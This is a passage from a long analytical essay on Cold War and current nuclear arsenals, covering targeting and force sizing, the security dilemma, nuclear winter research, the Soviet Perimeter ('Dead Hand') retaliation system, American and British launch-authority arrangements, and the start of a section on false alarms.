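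Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for McNamara, published the underlying estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). 400 one-megaton weapons reaching the Soviet Union would kill 74 million people, or 30 percent of the population, and destroy 76 percent of industry. Doubling that to 800 would raise the deaths to 39 percent but add only one percentage point to the industrial damage. McNamara set his threshold roughly where more weapons would add little damage, and he used it to refuse the armed services' requests for more. Nobody had shown that Soviet leaders would be deterred by the risk of losing a quarter of their people but not by the risk of losing a tenth.

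Even this standard explains only a small part of the arsenal. Meeting it at the pessimistic survival rate required 2,500 warheads, and in 1967 the United States had more than twelve times as many. If bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each had to meet the standard alone, the total would be 7,500, still less than a quarter of the stockpile. Most of the rest were shorter-range weapons such as artillery shells, air-defense missiles and depth charges. The United States had bought many of them in the 1950s as a cheaper way to defend Europe than matching the Soviet army.

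### Aiming at the other side's weapons

McNamara used his standard to judge budgets, but the war plans also aimed at military targets, including Soviet nuclear weapons. These targets were attractive because a missile destroyed in its silo cannot kill anyone, and because a threat to strike military bases may be more credible than a threat to destroy cities and lose one's own in return.

A rival has a limited number of cities to target, but it can always build more silos. If planners assign two warheads to each silo, every 100 new Soviet silos create a demand for 200 more American warheads. The incentive to target silos grew once missiles could carry several warheads, because one attacking missile might then destroy two or three in their silos. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball found that the list of potential targets for American nuclear weapons grew from about 25,000 in 1974 to 40,000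 in 1980.

McNamara had briefly favored this kind of targeting. In a 1962 speech he said the main aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilian population. He retreated from the idea partly because the Air Force used it to justify larger requests. A force that could destroy most of the enemy's missiles would also look very much like preparation for a first strike.

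Planners need still more weapons if they want to be nearly certain of hitting each target. If each weapon has an even chance of reaching its target, two give a 75 percent chance that at least one arrives, and reaching 85 percent takes a third. For the first integrated American war plan, the high command set a minimum of 75 percent, but the planners averaged 85 percent, according to records described in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

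### Worst-case estimates and rival services

Planners also had to guess how many weapons the other side would soon have. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, helped by photographs from the first spy satellites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably about four.

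Kennedy's administration had already started a large buildup by then and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech, McNamara conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He still defended the decision, because nobody knew in 1961 whether the Soviet Union would build as fast as it could. Guessing too high wastes money, but guessing too low may leave the country open to attack, so most officials will prefer to guess high. If both rivals do this, each builds to counter a force the other does not yet have, which gives the other a reason to build it.

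The armed services asked for even more than the intelligence seemed to require. In 1957 the US Army projected a need for 151,000 nuclear weapons, most of them for the battlefield, according to Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998). Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, wanted as many as 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Navy leaders argued that a modest fleet of missile submarines could deter a Soviet attack on its own, which gave the Air Force a strong reason to emphasize military targets that only a much larger force could cover.

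In the Soviet Union, much of the pressure to build more weapons came from manufacturers. Around the end of the Cold War, researchers for the Pentagon contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet officers, analysts and industrial managers. The interviewees described design bureaus that competed to produce missiles for the same missions, and factories that delivered more weapons than the armed services had requested. Industry officials objected to proposed cuts in missile numbers, saying they would cause unemployment. One general said the enemy had taken over the armed forces when Dmitri Ustinov, who had run the defense industries, became defense minister. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded that the industrialists had so much power over force levels.

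### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure. The second state responds, and the first may end up no safer than before, even if neither wants anything the other has.

Nearly all of BDM's Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Some of their evidence came from satellite photographs of American missile silos, which looked poorly protected and stood close together. The Soviet high command reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for firing first. The Soviet Union meanwhile built its own heavy land-based missiles, which Washington considered destabilizing. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Moscow relied on them because they were cheaper and because Soviet geography made it hard to deploy submarines.

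Each side also kept an option to attack preemptively if it saw the other preparing to strike. American plans consistently included one, and seeing them would probably not have reassured Soviet generals. Defenses also made the other side feel less safe. The United States developed missiles with multiple warheads partly to overwhelm a Soviet missile defense, and those warheads then threatened Soviet silos.

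There is good evidence that the arms race was not entirely a chain of such reactions. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, John Hines (1995) concluded from his interviews for the BDM study that Soviet force building was "relatively unresponsive" to American actions. The stockpile figures partly support this. Between 1967 and 1986 the American total fell by about 8,000 while the Soviet total rose by more than 30,000. The comparison is imperfect because the American decline was mostly in short-range weapons, and the number of American warheads on long-range missiles rose. Still, fear of the United States seems to explain why Soviet leaders wanted a large force better than it explains why their factories kept producing weapons after they had one.

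In a current example, China is loading missiles into new silo fields and developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think its recent deployment of a few warheads with operational forces is probably meant to strengthen its ability to retaliate. American advocates of a larger arsenal cite China's deployments as a reason to put more warheads on US missiles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The Trump administration also plans a missile defense, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. If Chinese planners expect it to stop some of their warheads, they have a reason to build more.

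### What planners expected a war to do

The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, was the first American plan to combine the attacks of all the services. It had 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union and the rest in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. Its 16 options differed mainly in how much time the forces had to prepare, from an immediate launch of those on alert to a launch of all of them after 28 hours.

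In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg recalled drafting a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1961, asking how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the US nuclear war plan were carried out. The Chiefs answered with a graph that started at 275 million deaths and rose to 325 million within six months. In reply to a further question, they estimated about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps another 100 million from fallout in allied Western Europe, and up to 100 million more in neutral or neighboring countries such as Finland, Austria and India.

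The estimated death toll was around 600 million, a fifth of the people then alive. It did not include Americans killed in retaliation, and Ellsberg said it left out deaths from fire, which the planners considered too hard to predict. His account depends heavily on memory, because he lost his copies of the papers. Declassified records do confirm the worry about fallout. According to Burr and Savranskaya, radiation from the planned strikes would have exceeded limits the Joint Chiefs themselves had set.

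Soviet leaders received similar news at a command exercise in 1972, when officers briefed them on an American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then had to push a button as part of the exercise. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" and asked the defense minister whether this was definitely an exercise. One man's recollection two decades later is weak evidence for the trembling, but other testimony from the interviews supports the general picture. A Defense Ministry study had found in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, yet the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled after that.

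### Nuclear winter

These estimates did not include what smoke might do to the climate. Burning cities would produce black soot, which would rise as sunlight warmed it. If enough reached the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air, it could spread around the world and dim the sun for years.

Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues brought the danger of nuclear winter to wide attention in a 1983 paper in *Science*. In their simulations of wars involving several thousand megatons, temperatures over land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons could have severe effects if the targets were cities. The United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads by this time. Some of BDM's interviewees said that Soviet analysts had discussed the climate effects in the 1970s, but the arsenals were already enormous by then.

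The 1983 model was simple and left out the heat that oceans would supply. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used more detailed models and found a milder cooling, closer to a "nuclear fall", though they still expected serious harm to agriculture. In more recent climate models, soot stays in the stratosphere for years, which makes the longer-term danger look worse again.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) combined such models with estimates of crop, livestock and fish production. In their largest scenario, the United States, Russia and their allies exploded 4,400 warheads and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. About 360 million people died from the direct effects, and more than 5 billion had no food by the end of the second year. In the scenarios for a war between India and Pakistan, 250 million to 2.5 billion people had no food, depending on the number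 and size of the weapons. The researchers assumed that international food trade stopped. People would presumably adapt in some ways the model left out, but they might also lose fuel, fertilizer and working governments.

Critics have concentrated on the soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional nuclear war and found that too little soot reached the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and his colleagues answered that Reisner's team had modeled a suburban area with too little to burn. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in 2020 that the result depended strongly on the amount of fuel. When fuel was sparse, most of the smoke stayed low and soon washed out. The disagreement is largely about how modern cities burn, which nobody can test at full scale. After reviewing the subject in 2025, the US National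 Academies reported large uncertainties at every stage, from the choice of targets to the effects on food.

Mass starvation in countries far from a nuclear war remains a serious possibility, though no government chose its arsenal to threaten that. Ignorance of the consequences is only a partial excuse, because by 1961 American planners already expected their weapons to kill perhaps 100 million people in countries outside the war, and the war plan took effect anyway.

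### Whether anyone wanted doomsday

Some leaders spoke calmly of mass death. Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow in 1957 that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. During the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro urged Nikita Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba. In the early 1980s he again suggested nuclear strikes to Soviet officials, and stopped only after they briefed him on what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment.

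American officials could be just as cold. Fred Kaplan reports in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that Power said that if two Americans and one Russian were alive at the end of a war, the Americans would have won. SIOP-62 would have struck China even if China had stayed out of the war. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that a plan to kill millions of Chinese people in a war that was not theirs was not a good plan. According to Ellsberg, he was the only senior commander at the meeting to object.

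Others thought a nuclear war might be worth fighting to win. In *Victory Is Possible* (1980), the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that the United States should plan to defeat the Soviet state, and that offensive strikes combined with strong defenses might hold American deaths to about 20 million. The historian Richard Pipes had argued in the late 1970s that Soviet leaders also believed in victory. Soviet doctrine officially allowed for victory, but the BDM interviewees said nobody in the leadership believed in it. The interviewees had reason to present themselves as cautious, but the 1968 study suggests their pessimism was not just hindsight.

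None of these people seems to have wanted to wipe out humanity, but their cases show that not everyone in authority was trying above all to avoid it. Mao and Power accepted the risk of a catastrophe, Castro intended to bring on a nuclear war under certain conditions, and Gray and Payne wanted a victory that left their own country able to recover. A casual attitude to mass death also didn't reliably lead to a large arsenal. China tested its first bomb under Mao and then kept a few hundred warheads for decades. The United States had more than 20,000 in 1984, when Ronald Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Ozimek 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

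### The cuts since the 1980s

The American stockpile is now 88 percent below its peak, and the Russian one about 89 percent below the Soviet peak. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to eliminate all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The START I treaty of 1991 reduced long-range weapons. Later that year George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty. By then South Africa had dismantled all six of its bombs.

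These cuts make it hard to argue that deterrence forces arsenals to grow. Britain and France also faced the Soviet Union, and neither ever had much more than 500 warheads, though both could rely on the United States as an ally. Deterrence gave governments a reason to want some weapons that would survive an attack, but the number they built depended heavily on targeting policy, bad intelligence and domestic politics, all of which governments can change.

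But the largest cuts came as the political conflict between the two countries was ending, so they are weaker evidence that rivals can disarm while they still fear each other. SIPRI expects the long decline in the world total to reverse in the coming years, because the nuclear states are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster. The reductions also may not have removed the danger to the rest of the world. The United States and Russia still have about 8,100 usable warheads, nearly twice as many as exploded in the war Xia and her colleagues modeled.

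## Perimeter and other arrangements for retaliation after the leaders are dead

A missile that survives a first strike is useless unless someone can order its launch. Wohlstetter listed this problem among the obstacles a second-strike force must overcome, and buying more warheads does not solve it. The Soviet Union addressed it with Perimeter, a system of sensors, bunkers and radio-carrying rockets that could pass a launch order to the missile force after the country's leaders had died. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, and Russia still has it.

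Writers use the name Perimeter in different ways. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, a post on his website about Russian nuclear forces, uses it only for the rockets, one of several means of delivering an order. He treats the popular nickname, "the Dead Hand," as a loose label for the whole Soviet approach to command. Some witnesses who contradict each other about the Dead Hand may therefore have been describing different equipment.

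### Why the Soviet Union built it

Work on Perimeter began in 1974. At the time, launch orders went out over a command network called Signal, and some insiders doubted that the chain of command would work during an attack. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the interview volume of the BDM study, includes testimony from one of them, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov. He said that the leaders who really understood the equipment did not believe that the communications, launchers and missiles could survive an American strike and respond effectively. The officers' behavior also raised doubts. Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes exercises in which many officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to confirm it, though a real attack might have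 left no headquarters to answer.

The leaders also had little time. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact. Radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first explosion, and an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. That left a little over ten minutes to decide, which Korobushin considered enough. A missile fired from a submarine near the Soviet coast, or from Western Europe, would have left much less.

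The United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, and Soviet officials feared that they could hit Moscow in about six minutes. Vitalii Kataev, who dealt with arms policy for the Communist Party's Central Committee, reasoned that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. American officials said the Pershings' range was too short to reach Moscow. The decision to develop Perimeter came nine years before the deployment, so the Pershings cannot explain it, but they made decapitation look more likely while engineers were testing the system. So did the poor health of Soviet leaders such as Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country from February 1984 until he died in March 1985 and spent much of that time in hospital.

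Flight tests of the command rocket began in 1979. On 13 November 1984 the General Staff, the highest military body, rehearsed most of the sequence. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the rehearsal from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart, in what seemed to be an ordinary test.

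### How the system works

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet command systems, gave the most detailed public account of the sequence when Nicholas Thompson interviewed him for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a 2009 article in *Wired*. The sequence below combines his account with details from Blair and Podvig.

1. Human: in a crisis, the leaders or the General Staff switch the system on by sending a "preliminary command".
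2. Automatic: sensors monitor the country for the flash, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions.
3. Automatic: if the sensors register an attack, the equipment tests the communication links to the General Staff. If the links work, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because someone who could order retaliation is presumably still alive.
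4. Automatic: if the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. Human, by most accounts: the officers decide whether to fire the command rockets.
6. Automatic: the rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting launch codes.
7. Automatic: the missiles in surviving silos launch without any action by their crews.

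According to Blair, the preliminary command also contains part of the codes that the General Staff withholds to keep lower ranks from launching on their own, so the bunker crew can do nothing until it arrives. Yarynich says a high official would send it in a crisis, but Podvig says the leaders would normally wait until early warning had detected an attack. The system would be live for minutes in Podvig's account, but might be live for weeks if it were activated in a crisis, as Yarynich describes.

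The fifth step matters most to anyone who wants a human in control. Hoffman describes three officers in a globe-shaped bunker who would have a short checklist: the leaders have given permission in advance, contact with them has been lost, and sensors have detected nuclear explosions. Yarynich called these officers a "last layer of sanity". He thought they might refuse to fire, since retaliation would be pointless if half the globe was already in ruins. Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would press the button after completing the checklist.

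One incident offers evidence of how Soviet officers behaved. Yarynich wrote that the Rocket Forces' command center once issued a preliminary command by mistake, and Podvig relays that only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error. But those officers were at peace and could check by telephone. The crew in the bunker would get its authority only after the sensors had registered explosions and the lines to Moscow had gone dead, so it would have far less reason to suspect a mistake.

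### The dispute over a fully automatic version

A fully automatic version would fire the command rockets based on the sensors and the communications check alone, without a decision by the officers. The witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever had one.

| Witness | Position | Account of a fully automatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | In place, but switched on only in a crisis |
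| Kataev, 1993 | Former Central Committee official | Operational by the early 1980s, with people activating it in a crisis |
| Danilevich, 1992 | Former General Staff adviser on doctrine | Explored, then halted as too dangerous and unreliable |
| Surikov, 1993 | Missile engineer | Designed, then rejected |
| Blair, 1993 | American researcher | Fielded, but a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" |
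| Yarynich, 2009 | Retired colonel, command systems | Not fielded: duty officers had the final decision |
| Thompson, 2009 | American journalist | Follows Yarynich |
| Hoffman, 2009 | American journalist | Considered and rejected in favor of duty officers |

Surikov gave the most specific testimony. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would fire the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. The head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved it. Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and that it "was never realized".

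Nine months earlier, Korobushin had told the same interviewer that the system was in place and that nobody would need to push a button. Either he was describing a device he had recommended rejecting, or Surikov was wrong about Korobushin's part in it. Korobushin had some motive to exaggerate, because he brought up the system while explaining to an American why American plans to attack the Soviet leadership would have been futile. The interview also took place in Kataev's office, with Kataev joining in, although Hines and colleagues had tried to question people alone so that they would not influence each other. Kataev's agreement with Korobushin is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

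The American accounts overlap as well. Thompson's article relied heavily on Yarynich, whom Hoffman also interviewed, so three of the names in the table partly reflect what one man knew. Blair wrote in 1993 of warheads launching "automatically", but he mentioned the small team even then, and by 2007 he called the system semi-automatic. The one real difference between his account and Yarynich's may be whether the team could refuse to act.

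An internal Central Committee document from 1985 is stronger evidence than any of these recollections because it was written at the time. According to Podvig's analysis, summarized in The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), the document discussed a fully automatic system that senior officials could activate in advance during a crisis, and included a complaint that the proposal was getting too little attention. Officials are unlikely to have written this about a system that had been operational for several years. The document is consistent with Surikov's and Danilevich's accounts but hard to reconcile with Kataev's.

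Engineers had also considered a dead man's switch. After activation, the command rockets would have launched themselves unless they received an order to stop within a set time. The Insider, drawing on Podvig's work, reports that the planners dropped this design because they feared nobody would be able to halt it. The design was close to what Kahn had imagined, and he had raised the same objection.

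In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", but in 2026 he wrote that the capability to work in an automatic mode had existed in the 1980s. Both statements can be true if the first is about the rockets and the second about the command posts that fire them, or if the equipment allowed an automatic mode that commanders did not use. The second reading would explain part of the conflict in the testimony, because Korobushin could have been right that the equipment existed while Yarynich was right about how people operated it. It would still contradict Surikov's claim that nobody ever built the trigger.

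The evidence best supports the view that Perimeter automated nearly every step except its activation and the decision in the bunker. No public document proves that the duty officers were really free to refuse, or shows exactly which sensor readings would have counted as an attack. People outside the Russian military also can't rule out that commanders put an automatic mode into service for a time.

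### What is known of the system today

According to Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, Sergei Karakaev, the head of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty and could carry an order by rocket to launchers that other channels failed to reach. That description matches Podvig's view of Perimeter as a backup communication system. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, threatened Donald Trump on social media by reminding him of the Dead Hand during a quarrel over the war in Ukraine. His remark contained no information about the system. Trump answered that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

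Better evidence comes from an investigation of Object 1335, a command post inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals, which Danish, British and Russian journalists published in September 2026. They examined about 2.5 million Russian documents, including procurement records, as well as satellite images. Major construction began in 2018 and used some 20,000 tonnes of steel. The complex has at least 24 underground chambers, and its main entrance is about 2.5 kilometers from the emergency exits. In 2020 Vladimir Putin told military leaders that an "absolutely secure" facility for controlling the nuclear forces was nearly complete, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bunker nucléaire de Poutine* (2026).

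Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) concluded that Russia had revived the Dead Hand. Podvig replied that nobody had ever deactivated it. A poster the journalists had found, about the history of the military unit at the site, dates the first proposals for a command post of "absolute" protection to 1975–1980 and the start of construction to 1982. Podvig thinks the poster leaves no doubt that the facility had been operating for some time. He sees the recent work as a large upgrade to one of several reserve command posts, which any nuclear state might want, and doesn't think it shows a new policy.

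Retired Russian officers have written openly about Perimeter's automation. Major General V. G. Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put the automation at Object 1335 on experimental combat duty. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023 after years of trials. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike", as quoted by The Insider, and that it could work in both an "automated" and an "automatic" mode. In Russian technical usage, an automated system assists a human operator, while an automatic one works without an operator.

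Khalin took part in the upgrade, so his claim deserves weight, but he described a capability and did not say that Russia keeps the facility in automatic mode. No one else with direct knowledge has said so either. Podvig also doubts that the choice of mode matters much at this point in the chain. If the rule is to launch once certain conditions hold, an operator who turns a key when a red light comes on differs little from a wire that does the same job. Podvig worries more about the assessment of early-warning data and the decision to send the preliminary command, where machines already do much of the work and a mistake could set off the rest of the chain.

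He assumes the operator has no discretion. If Yarynich was right about the crews, the person with the key is at least sometimes a safeguard. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who judged a satellite warning false in 1983, also had instructions he could have followed mechanically.

### A secret deterrent

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and keeps it secret because its leader wants to announce it at a party congress. The title character points out that a secret machine deters nobody. Perimeter had been on duty for more than eight years before Blair described it in an American newspaper. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation when Thompson's article appeared, takes its title from Strangelove's complaint.

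Keeping Perimeter secret may even have done harm. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership and its command posts more prominent targets. A president who believed that killing the leaders might prevent retaliation had more reason to consider trying it in a desperate crisis. Perimeter would have allowed the Soviets to retaliate anyway, but because it was secret, the president would not have known that.

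Yarynich, one of the builders, told Thompson that Perimeter was partly meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died, so he would not have to fire on the warning alone. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Soviet space engineer whom Thompson also quoted, said the purpose was to cool down "hotheads and extremists". For this to work, only Soviet leaders needed to know about the system.

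The logic is sound as far as it goes. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that a warning is real, and s the chance that retaliation would still happen if he waited and the attack came. Let F be the cost of firing on a false alarm, and M the cost, in his eyes, of failing to retaliate after a real attack. Assuming that missiles fired now will reach their targets, he prefers to fire if

p × (1 − s) × M > (1 − p) × F.

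Suppose a leader considers launching on a false alarm as bad as failing to retaliate against a real attack. If he believes his forces have only a 20 percent chance of retaliating after he is killed, he will fire once he is about 56 percent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90 percent, he will wait until he is about 91 percent sure. Given a warning that seems 70 percent likely to be real, he would therefore fire without Perimeter but wait with it.

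But Perimeter could protect only the order to launch. If the leader expected an attack to destroy most of the missiles in their silos, he might still think that retaliation had only a 40 percent chance of succeeding. He would then fire once he thought the attack was about 63 percent likely to be real. A state that wants its leaders to wait therefore also needs missiles that can survive an attack.

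The testimony about Soviet practice is also less comforting than Yarynich's explanation. Korobushin said the main objective had been a force that could launch as soon as it detected an American launch, and asked why else the country would have paid for missiles that were ready in 60 seconds. Surikov went further and described the basic posture as preemption. Danilevich thought that better early warning and faster missiles had removed the need for an automatic trigger, which makes launching quickly a substitute for the Dead Hand. Podvig disagrees with all three and holds that since the early 1970s the Soviet forces had planned mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If he is right, the builders' explanation is plausible, but no Soviet leader is known to have held back because he had Perimeter.

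Perimeter lowers the risk that a leader will fire on a false alarm, but having it active at the worst moment of a crisis creates some risk too. Switching on a backup system is a smaller step than ordering a nuclear war, so a frightened leader might do it more readily. Once it is on, a nuclear explosion in a limited war, combined with a failure of communications, might be enough to leave the decision to launch to a few officers underground. Nobody has published the data needed to say which risk is larger.

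None of this explains why Moscow hid the system, since leaders can wait just as calmly when the enemy knows about it. The Soviet military kept almost everything secret, and disclosure would have helped the Americans find the bunkers and rockets or interfere with the radio links. Podvig offers a clue when he writes that the leaders would presumably have activated the automatic version, proposed in 1985, at the start of a crisis and informed the adversary. Such an announcement could have deterred an attack, but an opponent who first heard of the system in the middle of a confrontation might well have taken it for a bluff.

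### Perimeter and Kahn's criteria

Kahn's six desirable qualities of a deterrent show how much the Soviet designers gave up by keeping people in the system.

| Quality | Kahn's doomsday machine | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Completely | Very, though it threatens no more than the surviving missiles can do |
| Inexorable | Completely | Largely, once active, unless the duty officers refuse |
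| Persuasive | Very, if known | Not at all until 1993, moderately since |
| Cheap | Perhaps | Yes, compared with the arsenal it serves |
| Non-accident-prone | No | Fairly good when switched off, unknown in a crisis |
| Controllable | No | Yes, until the command rockets fly |

Perimeter did not have to make retaliation certain, because the forces behind it were so large. Beudot puts the Soviet land-based missile force of 1985 at 1,398 launchers with at least 6,420 warheads. If nine-tenths of the warheads had been lost, about 640 would have remained. That is well above the 400 on which McNamara based his standard, although many were smaller than the one-megaton weapons in his estimates. Even a 50 percent chance that the officers would obey should have been enough to deter an attack, if anyone in Washington had known about the system.

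The cost is hard to establish. The system needs a few rockets, some bunkers and a lot of radio equipment. *Денят на Страшния съд*, a Bulgarian news report on the 2026 investigation, cites the journalists' estimate that the work at Object 1335 cost hundreds of millions of pounds. It also lists three generations of command rockets, the first in silos and the later two on mobile launchers, with a fourth planned for 2025. Russia has clearly paid to keep the system going for four decades, but the sum is small for a country that maintains thousands of warheads.

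Perimeter does best on control, the criterion on which the doomsday machine did worst. Its owner can leave it off in peacetime, and anyone who reaches the duty officers before they fire can presumably stop them. Control ends once the command rockets launch, since no published account describes a way to cancel the order during their half-hour flight. On this evidence, the Soviet Union took the third step of the six-step argument seriously and made its retaliation much harder to stop, but refused, probably more than once, to make it impossible to stop.

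### American and British arrangements

The United States faced the same problem and found some of the same solutions. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, which the Air Force operated from 1963 to 1991, carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead, first on small rockets in Nebraska and later on Minuteman missiles in Missouri. The transmitter was designed to broadcast a recorded launch order to forces across much of the hemisphere. Korobushin saw the Soviet work as a response to this kind of American technology and claimed that the Soviet version was better. The important difference was that American crews would have had to check the message's codes and decide whether to obey, while Soviet missiles in their silos would have launched on the signal itself.

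The Strategic Air Command also kept a general in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, aboard an aircraft called Looking Glass. From 1967 a crew on board could launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the underground launch centers were out of action. Here too a machine would have replaced the missile crews, and people in a place that was hard to destroy would have decided whether to launch.

The United States relied more on delegation. LeMay's secret agreement of 1950 was an early attempt, and in 1957 President Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. Ellsberg later found that commanders in the Pacific had passed similar authority to their subordinates. Blair dates these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and describes them as an American version of the doomsday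 machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". Commanders could launch under much the same conditions as Perimeter, when there were signs of nuclear explosions at home and no contact with the national leadership.

Declassified records show that until October 1968, US instructions called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack on the United States, even if the attack was accidental or non-nuclear. Lyndon Johnson's government changed them to allow a more limited response. The United States also kept its delegation of launch authority secret for decades, so the puzzle of why a state would hide a deterrent applies to it as well as to the Soviet Union.

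An American commander with delegated authority had to judge for himself whether the conditions for using it were met. Soviet officers had no such authority until the equipment detected that the conditions were met. The automation therefore limited these officers as well as helping them to act, which would have suited a leadership that feared losing control of its own generals. This is one reason to doubt that more automation always means less restraint. As far as the public record shows, the United States never connected sensors to launch authority in this way, though some American writers have since proposed an AI counterpart to Perimeter.

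In Britain, each new prime minister writes the same letter by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. Each letter is kept in a safe on board. If a commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government, he opens the letter and follows its instructions. According to former officials, the prime minister can order him to retaliate or not to retaliate, leave the decision to him, or place the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

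This simple method is possible because the submarine is hard to find. Its crew can wait for hours or days and listen for signs of life in Britain, reportedly including the BBC's domestic radio service, so no sensor has to establish within minutes that the country has been attacked. The crew is also technically able to fire without a code from London, so the state depends on the crew's discipline.

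The letters offer an unusual way out of Kavka's paradox because they make bluffing easy. A British prime minister can secretly order a submarine commander not to retaliate, and the threat works just as well because an enemy doesn't know what the letter says. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said later that he would have retaliated if it had become necessary, and that he could never have forgiven himself afterwards.

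## How a deterrent could be set off by mistake

A nuclear war that nobody wants could begin in at least three ways. Leaders might fire because their sensors wrongly report an attack. A weapon might explode, or a crew might launch one, without an order from the leaders. Or two rivals might each take precautions that look to the other like preparations for an attack, until one of them decides to strike first. False alarms are the best documented of the three, mostly in American records.

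### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

In 1979 data from American satellites and radars went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command, NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command and to two command centers serving the Pentagon. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes what happened when a signal looked odd. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If they thought the threat might be real, they called a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

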